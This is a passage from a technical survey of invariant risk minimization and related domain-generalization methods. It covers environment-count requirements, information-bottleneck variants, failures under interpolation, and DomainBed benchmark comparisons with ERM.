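Another question in the slides is whether stronger assumptions could reduce the number of environments from $d_e + 1$ to something like $\sqrt{d_e}$ or $\log d_e$. Several methods achieve such reductions in the linear model by making a stronger assumption than IRM does, that the distribution of the invariant features given the label is the same in every environment.

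*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) replaces IRM's difficult optimization with standard linear algebra. Its first method, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for label 1 in each environment. These averages differ only because of the spurious features, so the method finds the directions in which they vary, discards those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. It needs $d_e + 1$ environments, as IRM does, but it cannot get stuck in a local minimum. In the two-environment example, it discards only the direction $(1, -1)$ and keeps the misleading projection.

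The second method, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead of averages. If the spurious variance differs between two environments, then subtracting one covariance matrix from the other cancels the invariant part:

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, BB^\top$$

$B$ describes how the spurious features enter the observed input. The invariant directions are those in which this difference is zero, so two environments are enough however many spurious features there are. In the example above, the variances are equal, so the difference is zero in every direction and the method learns nothing. If the second environment had a spurious variance of 4, the method would identify the invariant feature.

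Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to $k$ classes and lowers the requirement to about $d_e/k + 1$ environments. Each class has its own mean in each environment, so one environment can reveal several spurious directions. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the second class adds no information because its mean is the negative of the first class's mean.

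The algorithm in *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$, assuming that each environment changes the covariances of the spurious features at random. It divides the environments into small groups. With the first group, it finds the largest set of directions whose covariances match across the group and discards the others. It then repeats this on the remaining directions with a new group. The invariant features always match. A combination of spurious features may match in one group by coincidence, but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round can remove at least about half of the remaining spurious directions, so removing 1,000 of them takes about ten rounds.

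Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still fail with random covariances. If there are $d_e$ or fewer environments and the means are linearly independent, there is a purely spurious feature on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Information is lost because IRM uses all the environments at once, so it can select a single combination that happens to suit them all.

| Method | Environments needed | With 100 spurious features | What must differ between environments |
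|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | $d_e + 1$ | 101 | Means |
| ISR-Mean | $d_e + 1$ | 101 | Means |
| ISR-Mean for k classes | about $d_e/k + 1$ | 11 with ten classes | Means of each class |
| Iterative feature matching | order of $\log d_e$ | depends on constants | Covariances, at random |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Overall spurious variance |

This reduction in the number of environments depends heavily on the assumptions. If hospitals differ in only a few respects, the covariances will not all vary at random between them. Chen and colleagues mention that their model allows an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call that algorithm extremely brittle. Requiring features to have the same distribution given the outcome in every environment can also select the wrong features, as in the three-variable example from the first section.

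Tests on data that satisfy the assumptions agree with the theory. With five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor once there were more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two environments when the variances differed. On a Gaussian dataset with 32 spurious features and between 3 and 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared.

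For neural networks, Wang and colleagues first train the network normally and then apply their methods to its last hidden layer. They test this on three datasets with known spurious attributes: bird photographs with land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), celebrity portraits where hair color correlates with gender (CelebA), and sentence pairs where negation words correlate with contradiction (MultiNLI). The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and attribute.

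| Dataset | ERM | ERM with ISR-Mean | ERM with ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The gains are large, but each dataset has only two environments, so the theorem for ISR-Mean would apply only if there were a single spurious dimension. The test also uses combinations that occur in training, which is easier than testing on a new environment. When the original network was trained to do well on its worst group, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.7.

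Iterative feature matching is harder to apply to neural networks. Its first stage ignores the labels, so a flexible network could satisfy it with features that carry no useful information. For their image experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore tested only a related method that matches features and trains the classifier at the same time. Matching features at several layers worked better than matching them only at the last layer.

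### When the invariant features determine the label

In the Gaussian model, spurious features add information about the label that the invariant features lack, but in many image datasets, as in the cow example, they add nothing beyond what the invariant features already provide. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that invariance is too weak a requirement for classification in such cases.

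Suppose the label equals an invariant bit $x_1$, and a spurious bit $x_2$ usually agrees with it. Consider the classifier that predicts 1 when

$$w_1\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + w_2\left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \geq 0$$

Any weights with $w_1 > |w_2|$ give zero errors in every training environment, so all these classifiers are optimal there and IRM does not favor $w_2 = 0$, even with infinitely many environments. Their predictions differ only when $x_2$ takes new values. For example, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$ gets the wrong label. IRM loses signal in a similar way when a large network fits every training example.

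What matters here is the support of the features, the set of values they can take. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classification with fully informative invariant features:

- If there is a gap between the invariant features of the two classes in training, and test values can fall anywhere, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. If all the training cows weigh over 500 kg and all the calves under 400 kg, the data do not show where between those weights the boundary lies.
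- If every combination of invariant and spurious features possible at test time also occurs in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even when they use spurious features.
- If only the invariant features stay within their training range, both ERM and IRM can fail.

Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the outcomes determine the slope of the line and the same slope applies outside the training range.

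The third case can be solved by adding the information bottleneck, a criterion that favors representations that keep as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. In the two-bit example, suppose $x_2$ agrees with $x_1$ 90% of the time. Keeping both bits takes 1.47 bits of information, and keeping $x_1$ alone takes 1 bit. Both give zero errors, so the bottleneck selects $x_1$. Keeping only $x_2$ also takes 1 bit but gives a 10% error rate.

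The bottleneck cannot replace invariance, though. If the label depends on two invariant bits plus noise, and a single spurious bit predicts the label better in training, the bottleneck favors the spurious bit. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine both criteria in IB-IRM, which adds a penalty $\gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ on the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective. The variance is a proxy for the output's information content, which is hard to compute. Removing the IRMv1 penalty gives IB-ERM. In theory, IB-ERM works when the invariant features are fully informative, and IRM works when they are only partly informative. IB-IRM works in both cases under further conditions.

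| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, no flipped labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two versions of Colored MNIST closely match the theory. On the photographs, however, IB-ERM has the highest accuracy, and adding the IRMv1 penalty doesn't improve it. IB-ERM also did better in a linear version of the cow and camel problem with six environments, where its error was 2%, compared with 43% for IB-IRM. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when it's unclear which case applies, but these results suggest that the combination is hard to tune.

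The bottleneck can also speed up training. In the two-bit example, gradient descent on the ordinary (ERM) loss takes a very long time to stop using $x_2$. In one calculation, by the time training with the bottleneck had reduced the weight on $x_2$ to 0.1% of the weight on $x_1$, the ratio under ERM was still at least 9%.

### When exact IRM is the right choice

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare how much data ERM and IRM need. When only the input distribution changes, both methods approach the same solution as the data grow, and neither is clearly better with finite data. When there are hidden confounders, or the inputs include effects of the outcome, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM gets close to the right predictor in a class of polynomial models. This fits the first two rows of the table above, where IRM does much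 better than ERM on the original Colored MNIST but barely better when the digit determines the label.

A more general guarantee comes from Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They split the input into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and allow every environment in which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays the same. The relations need not be linear or Gaussian. For squared error, they prove that an exact solution to a strict form of IRM minimizes the worst-case risk under four conditions:

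- Every continuous representation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others.
- The training data cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The probability density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification, the last condition instead requires that at least two labels be possible at every value of $X_1$. This excludes the cow problem, where shape determines the label. The second condition is a form of the support overlap that Ahuja and colleagues found necessary.

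Most of the difficulty is in the first condition, which assumes that stability in training carries over to new environments. This assumption fails in the two-environment Gaussian example, because the projection is invariant in training but not when the spurious mean moves to $(-2, 0)$. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has yet found properties of the training environments that would ensure the assumption holds in their general setting.

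## Large networks that fit all their training data

The guarantees for the Gaussian model assume unlimited data from each environment. Real networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. This is called interpolation, and it often does little harm when the test data come from the training distribution. But an invariance penalty depends on training errors, so it measures almost nothing once those errors are gone.

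### Why the penalties vanish

Let a classifier have output $f(x)$ and labels $y = \pm 1$. The margin of an example is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. IRMv1 multiplies the output by a number $w$ and takes the derivative at $w = 1$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w} \log\left(1 + e^{-wm}\right)\Big|_{w=1} = -m \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

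The fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The gradient is therefore the margin times that probability, and it shrinks very quickly as the margin grows. The table gives the largest possible penalty when every training example has at least a given margin.

| Smallest margin | Probability of the wrong class | IRMv1 penalty per environment | Variance of risks, two environments |
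|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

These limits hold whichever features the network uses. A larger penalty weight helps little, because a network that fits all its data can shrink the penalty by scaling up its outputs. With a weight of 100,000, the penalty contributes at most 0.02 to the objective at margin 10 and 0.000002 at margin 15.

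Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a more general version for any loss that cannot be negative. If the gradient with respect to the multiplier changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$\left|\nabla_w R^e\right|^2 \leq 2L R^e$$

In the proof, one gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers the risk by at least $|\nabla_w R^e|^2 / 2L$. Since the risk cannot fall below zero, the gradient cannot be large when the risk is small.

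On Colored MNIST, a network has fewer images to memorize if it relies on color, the wrong feature, than if it relies on the digit. Color and label disagree in 15% of the training images, or 7,500 out of 50,000, while digit and label disagree in 12,500. Once a network has memorized the exceptions to its feature, its penalty is almost zero in either case. Memorization therefore makes it easier for a network to look invariant on the training data without being invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that flexible predictors can do this even with unlimited data.

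Arjovsky and colleagues were more hopeful about zero training error, because the best invariant predictor achieves it when the invariant features determine the label. But predictors that also use spurious features can achieve it too, as in the two-bit example of the previous section.

### The malign-overfitting theorem

A better penalty might seem to be the answer, since an invariant classifier may well exist among all those that fit the data. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some problems no method can find it. They study linear classifiers on Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions:

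$$x \mid y \sim N\left(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I\right)$$

The core signal $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The spurious signal $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to it, and its strength $\theta$ varies by environment between −1 and 1. The two training environments have $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, $N$ in total. A classifier with weights $w$ is invariant if $w \cdot \mu_s = 0$. In this model, V-REx, calibration in every environment, and matching the distribution of the output given the label all reduce to that condition.

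Wald and colleagues judge a classifier by its robust error, the highest error rate over all values of $\theta$. For a fixed $\theta$, the error rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds

$$\frac{w \cdot \mu_c + \theta \, w \cdot \mu_s}{\sigma \|w\|}$$

If $w \cdot \mu_s$ is at least as large as $w \cdot \mu_c$, some negative $\theta$ makes this zero or less, so the robust error is at least 50%.

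The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the training data with a normalized margin of at least $\gamma$, meaning that $y \, w \cdot x / \|w\|$ exceeds $\gamma\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for every example. The margin can be as small as one likes, but not zero. For $\theta_1 = 1$ and suitable values of $\theta_2$, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which all of the following hold with at least 99% probability:

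- A two-stage method that does not interpolate has a robust error below any chosen target.
- Simply averaging the examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that separates the data.
- If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, every learning rule that separates the data with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The proof first shows that a learner can do no better than to combine the training examples, as in $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. In high dimensions, any other direction is almost perpendicular to both signals, and the learner has no way of knowing which of them would be useful. For such a combination,

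$$w \cdot \mu_c \approx \|\mu_c\|^2 \sum_i \beta_i, \qquad w \cdot \mu_s \approx \|\mu_s\|^2 \sum_i \theta_i \beta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the value of $\theta$ in the environment of example $i$.

If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, invariance requires the weights of the examples from the first environment to sum to zero. But the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the margin on each example comes mainly from its own weight. Separating the first environment's examples therefore requires these weights to have a clearly positive sum, which brings in the spurious signal. The vector $\mu_c$ would separate the data without that signal, but a learner cannot estimate $\mu_c$ precisely enough from the data.

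For example, suppose the environments have 800 and 100 examples, all with equal weights, and $\mu_s$ is twice as long as $\mu_c$. Then $w \cdot \mu_s$ is about $(800 \times 4)/900 \approx 3.6$ times $w \cdot \mu_c$, so the classifier does worse than chance when $\theta$ is below about −0.28.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers and assumes the learner knows nothing about the two signals in advance. Pretraining or a suitable architecture might supply some of that knowledge. The theorem also limits how far the spurious signal may reverse in training. If the environments are equally large, $\theta_2$ must be above about −0.01, and a strongly negative value is allowed only if the second environment is thousands of times smaller than the first.

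Wald and colleagues also find that IRMv1, with the logistic loss and a weight-decay term that shrinks to zero, approaches the separating classifier with the largest margin. The theorem applies to this kind of classifier.

### Enforcing invariance in a second stage

The method that succeeds fits the data and enforces invariance separately:

1. Split each environment's data into two parts.
2. On the first part, compute one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by averaging the examples multiplied by their labels.
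3. On the second part, choose the combination $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$ that fits best, subject to the average output on positive examples being the same in both environments.

Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$. Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. The constraint selects $w_2 - 0.5w_1 = 0.5\mu_c$, which removes the spurious signal. The negative weight on $w_1$ extrapolates beyond the two environments, as in REx. The constraint works here because the last step fits only two numbers, and fits them to examples that were not used to compute $w_1$ and $w_2$.

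Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 and 100 examples, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had a clearly lower robust error than ERM. Above roughly 100 dimensions, these methods began to fit all the training data, and their advantage over ERM shrank as the dimension grew. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, did not fit all the training data and kept learning robust classifiers.

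They also tested the idea on Waterbirds, using features from a fixed, pretrained network and randomly expanding them to between 50 and 2,500 dimensions. The penalty was meant to equalize the share of waterbirds that the classifier misses on land and on water. In ordinary one-stage training, the penalty narrowed this gap until the classifier began to interpolate at about 1,000 dimensions, then stopped working. In the two-stage method, it narrowed the gap by 20% on average, whatever the dimension. The experiment supports applying the penalty to a very small model. It does not test the benefit of held-out data, because both stages used the whole training set.

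### When to switch on the penalty

Applying the penalty from the start, before the network fits its data and the penalty vanishes, also fails, as the simplified Colored MNIST problem shows. With squared error and the predictor $f = aD$, where $D$ is the digit's preliminary label, the IRMv1 penalty is $4a^2(a - 0.5)^2$. It is zero at the right answer, $a = 0.5$, but also at $a = 0$, which is roughly where an untrained network begins. Between them it peaks at 0.016. With a penalty weight of 10,000, this peak becomes a barrier of 156, while moving from $a = 0$ to $a = 0.5$ lowers the risk by only 0.25, so gradient descent gets stuck at about $a = 0.00005$.

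Such a barrier may explain why IRMv1 collapsed to predicting 0 in Huh and Baidya's experiments. Training that starts from the ERM solution doesn't meet this barrier, and the penalty can fall steadily until the predictor uses only the digit, so most researchers train with ERM first.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained nine methods on Colored MNIST after 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the data) of ERM. They used test accuracy to pick the best penalty weight and stopping point, which gave the methods an advantage, but all nine still failed from a random start. Too much ERM training could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Chen and colleagues likewise found that IRMv1 needed an exhaustive search over both pretraining time and penalty weight.

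A penalty that is too strong early in training can still be too weak later. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou also started networks from a nearly perfect solution, obtained by training on images without color. They then continued training on the colored images with six methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy fell as the networks gradually came to rely on color. Weak penalties seem a likelier cause than spurious solutions, because the extra solution described by Kamath and colleagues does not exist at this level of label noise, at least in the two-bit version of the problem.

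### Starting from richer features

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou conclude that the network should have all the useful features before a penalty is used to select among them. Their method, nicknamed Bonsai, first trains a network with ERM and divides the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. It then trains a new network to minimize the larger of the losses on these two groups. Further rounds add more groups. Finally, it trains a single network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear output for each, so that its representation must contain the features of all of them.

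In Colored MNIST, if the first network predicts the label from color, then color gives the correct label for every image in one group and the wrong label for every image in the other. The digit gives the correct label for 75% of the images in both groups, so the second network has to learn it.

The table gives test accuracy from four starting points. The researchers used test data to choose the settings, including the length of ERM training.

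| Method | Random start | After ERM | Rich features | Rich features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Gradient alignment | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Calibration penalty | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

For IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, rich features improve results by at most about one point over ERM training of the ideal length. Their main benefit is removing the need to find that length. Freezing the features, so that the penalty affects only the final classifier, helps IRMv1 most. This fits the finding that the penalties cannot keep a network at a good solution.

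The penalties still matter on Colored MNIST, where ERM fails even with rich features, but they hardly matter on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images. The networks were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on a fourth. With settings chosen on data from the training hospitals, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy and IRMv1 68.6%, and both varied widely between runs. On frozen rich features from two rounds, ERM reached 78.2% and IRMv1 78.0%, so the gain of more than nine points came from the representation, not the invariance penalty. A third round lowered ERM's accuracy to 72.9%.

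### Fewer parameters or less certainty

Sparse IRM, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes that the network has too much capacity. It learns a random mask that switches off part of the network to remove spurious features and leave less room for memorization. *RELand* (2023), which applies IRM to estimating landmine risk, uses a small network from the start.

Lin and colleagues (also 2022) instead attribute the problem to using a single best classifier when data are limited. Their method, Bayesian IRM, uses a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the classifiers that are plausible given the data. If the features are invariant, this posterior should be the same in every environment, as Yoshida and Naganuma explain. The method modifies the IRMv1 penalty accordingly, so that it depends less on one classifier that may have fitted noise.

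Other groups have tested both methods. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared them with IRMv1 and ERM in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* The table gives average accuracy over several test environments. In CIFAR-MNIST, each image combines a photograph, which determines the label, with a digit that is spuriously correlated with the label.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CIFAR-MNIST | CelebA | PACS |
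|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 40.4% | 72.4% | 70.0% |
| IRMv1 | 68.3% | 61.5% | 72.5% | 68.9% |
| Sparse IRM | 68.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% | 69.5% |
| Bayesian IRM | 68.7% | 63.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

The improvements over IRMv1 are small on every dataset, though real on CIFAR-MNIST, and neither method beats ERM on PACS. Varying the network's size tests the two diagnoses more directly. When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues widened the hidden layers of the Colored MNIST network beyond the usual 390 units, nearly every method lost accuracy. At 800 units or more, Sparse IRM and Bayesian IRM were among the three methods that kept their accuracy best. The third was BLOC-IRM, the researchers' own variant of the game between environments, which forces all environments to share one classifier.

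Yoshida and Slavakis tested Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM with a much larger network, ResNet-18. Bayesian IRM averaged 68.8% over four datasets, slightly above IRMv1's 68.2%. BLOC-IRM averaged only 64.2%, although its creators had found it more accurate than every other version of IRM. The two groups used different training settings, including batch size, so it's unclear whether network size explains the reversal.

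### Smaller batches

In the original Colored MNIST experiments, each update used all 50,000 training images, and most later studies did the same. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues suspect that such updates contain too little randomness to escape bad local minima. When they reran seven versions of IRM with batches of 1,024 images, the average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. The best of three techniques designed for large batches reached 67.6%.

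They measured this over 19 test environments, in which color disagreed with the label in anywhere from 5% to 95% of the images. The gap between the best and the worst environment shrank from 3.4 points to 2.0 for IRMv1, and from 8.8 to 1.7 for the game. Testing in a single environment can hide such gaps. With full batches, the game did better than IRMv1 in the usual test environment, where color disagrees with the label 90% of the time, but worse where they disagreed less than 40% of the time.

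Besides escaping local minima, another possible reason is that smaller batches have noisier gradients, which inflate the estimated penalty unless the code corrects for the noise.

### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis blame training environments that are too similar, a problem that they expect large networks to make worse. They want to apply the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty, but a weighted sum of these penalties does not correspond to any mixture of environments, because IRMv1 squares an average. They therefore square the gradient of each example first and then average:

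$$J_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)\right)^2\right]$$

One version of the method penalizes both the sum of the $J_e$ and their variance between environments. The other penalizes the worst combination of the $J_e$ and allows negative weights, as min-max REx does.

In the simplified digit problem, $J_e$ is 0.75 in both environments for the right predictor, $0.5D$. For the color predictor, $0.7C$, it is 1.27 in one environment and 0.73 in the other, so its average and variance across environments are both higher. IRMv1's penalties for the two predictors are much closer, at 0 and 0.02 respectively. But $J_e$ includes the noise in the labels, so comparing it between environments has the same weakness as V-REx when one environment is noisier. $J_e$ also vanishes when every example has a large margin, because each example's gradient vanishes. The method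 may make a network less likely to reach that state, but it does not restore the signal once the network has memorized its data.

On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, the variance version reached 68.1% test accuracy, the min-max version 66.8% and IRMv1 64.7%. In the last 50 epochs, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero and the new versions' penalties were higher, but IRMv1 had worse test results. With a network of 0.3 million parameters, the variance version beat IRMv1 by only 0.2 points and the min-max version beat it by 1.3.

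Yoshida and Slavakis used data from the test environment to choose these settings and averaged over only three runs. For PACS and another photograph collection, VLCS, they chose the settings using training environments. The variance version did not clearly improve on IRMv1 in these tests, scoring 75.9% on PACS and 58.4% on VLCS, compared with 75.5% and 58.4% for IRMv1. The results for both the variance version and rich feature construction come from the methods' own creators, and neither of the two outside comparisons includes rich feature construction.

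## Benchmarks against ordinary training

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often with settings chosen on test data. A fairer comparison uses the same networks, tuning effort and rule for choosing the final model for every method, including ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed for this purpose and trained 58,000 models with it. On average, neither IRM nor V-REx beat ERM.

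### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into three to six environments. Each environment serves in turn as the test environment, while the models train on the others. The benchmark covers 14 algorithms, including ERM, worst-case training, IRM, V-REx and several methods that match the distribution of the features across environments. The models for the two datasets of digits are small networks. For the other five datasets, the models are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and the training images are varied with random crops, flips and color changes.

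Every algorithm gets 20 random hyperparameter settings per test environment. For IRM and V-REx, the penalty weight ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the penalty switches on after anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include luck in the search. They compared three rules for choosing among the trained models:

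- Training validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation omits each training environment in turn and tests on the omitted one. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the training environments.
- Test validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test environment. To limit the use of test data, it considers only the final model for each setting.

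Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last rule an oracle and reject it as a way to compare methods, since it needs labelled data from the environment that is supposed to be unseen. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, had the highest average under all three rules.

| Method | Training validation | Leave-one-out | Test validation |
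|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-out validation, so the paper's claim that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule isn't quite right. However, no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

ERM's strength came partly from better networks. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points. The digit datasets use neither network, so the average gain on the other five is about 5 points. Competing methods also scored below their published results when tested under equal conditions. RSC, for example, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, the dataset of images in four styles, but reached 85.2% in DomainBed with training validation and 86.2% with test validation.

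### One dataset accounts for the deficit

The averages suggest that invariance penalties do slight harm everywhere, but the individual datasets do not. These are the accuracies under training validation.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Relation between color and label | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
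| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| PACS | Style of the image | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| Office-Home | Style of the image | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 46.1% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | Style of the image | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.6% |

Without DomainNet, ERM averages 70.9%, IRM 70.6% and V-REx 71.0%. DomainNet is by far the largest dataset, with 586,575 images in 345 classes, and the results of IRM and V-REx on it vary widely between runs. This looks more like a tuning problem than a drawback of invariance. With test validation, which does not allow early stopping, IRM's accuracy on DomainNet falls further, to 28.0%. Under the other selection rules, the chosen models may have come from earlier in training, before the penalty did much damage.

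The ranking of IRM and ERM under test validation also changed between versions of the study. In the first version, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms, and IRM led ERM by 69.2% to 68.9%. In the published version, IRM trailed by 66.9% to 68.7%, mainly because of lower results on DomainNet and Office-Home. An average over seven datasets is therefore a poor guide to small differences between these methods, but neither version gives a practical reason to prefer IRM on ordinary image data.

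### How the selection rule decides the result

On Colored MNIST, the rule matters more than the method. The column headings in the next table give how often color agrees with the label in the test environment. Models train on the other two environments.

| Rule and method | Test: color agrees 90% | Test: 80% | Test: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation, ERM | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% |
| Training validation, IRM | 72.5% | 73.3% | 10.2% |
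| Training validation, V-REx | 72.4% | 72.9% | 10.2% |
| Leave-one-out, ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-out, IRM | 46.7% | 51.2% | 23.1% |
| Leave-one-out, V-REx | 50.2% | 50.5% | 10.1% |
| Test validation, ERM | 71.8% | 72.9% | 28.7% |
| Test validation, IRM | 72.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Test validation, V-REx | 72.8% | 73.0% | 55.2% |

In the last column, color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. As in the original experiment, predicting from color is more accurate in these environments than predicting from the digit, so choosing models by their validation accuracy there favors the spurious feature. If one of the 20 settings has a penalty weight too weak to matter, or allows training to stop before the penalty takes effect, this rule will select the resulting model. IRM then gets 10.2%, about the same as ERM, even though other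 settings in the search work much better.

Leave-one-out validation fails in a different way in the first two columns. Suppose the training environments are the ones with 80% and 10% agreement. A model trained only on the first learns to follow color and is right 10% of the time on the second. A model trained only on the second learns to predict the opposite of what color suggests and is right 20% of the time on the first. Their average is 15%, so a model that guesses at random scores higher, at 50%, and is selected. That is presumably why most of the models chosen by this rule score about 50%. IRM's 23.1% in the last column may also reflect random guessing in one run rather than partial success, since its standard error of 10.7 points over three runs is what two runs at 10% and one at chance would produce.

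With test validation, IRM scores 58.5% when color reverses, about 30 points above ERM's 28.7%. But 58.5% is closer to chance than to the 75% achievable from the digit alone. The gap also overstates IRM's advantage, because a rule that allowed early stopping could have picked an untrained ERM network, which would have scored 50%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments. Training validation assumes that they are similar, and leave-one-out validation assumes that they all come from one distribution of environments. Invariance methods are meant for cases where the test environment is not similar to the training environments, so choosing their hyperparameters by training validation works against their purpose.

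The theory behind training validation bounds the test error by the training error plus a measure of how far apart the environments are. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022) examined many ERM models on three datasets and found that this theory does not tightly explain how well they do in new environments.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that test information can leak in through the range of hyperparameters researchers choose to search, even when the selection rule never uses test data. The paper recommends testing each trained model in several new environments, since settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit all of them. It also suggests starting from networks pretrained without labels.

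### Six linear unit tests

With large image datasets, it is hard to tell whether a method failed because of its objective, its tuning or the data. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces six small problems with known answers. Three of the five researchers, Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz, also worked on the original IRM paper.

The standard version of each problem has three environments with 10,000 examples each, five invariant features and five spurious ones. The first three problems are:

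- Example 1 is a regression with causes and effects of the outcome, like the three-variable example from the first section. The noise in the outcome differs between environments.
- Example 2 imitates the cows and camels. The animal determines the label, but its features are 100 times smaller than those of the background, which agrees with the label 95% to 99% of the time.
- Example 3 has two classes that lie close together along the invariant features. They lie further apart along the spurious features, but in a different direction in each environment.

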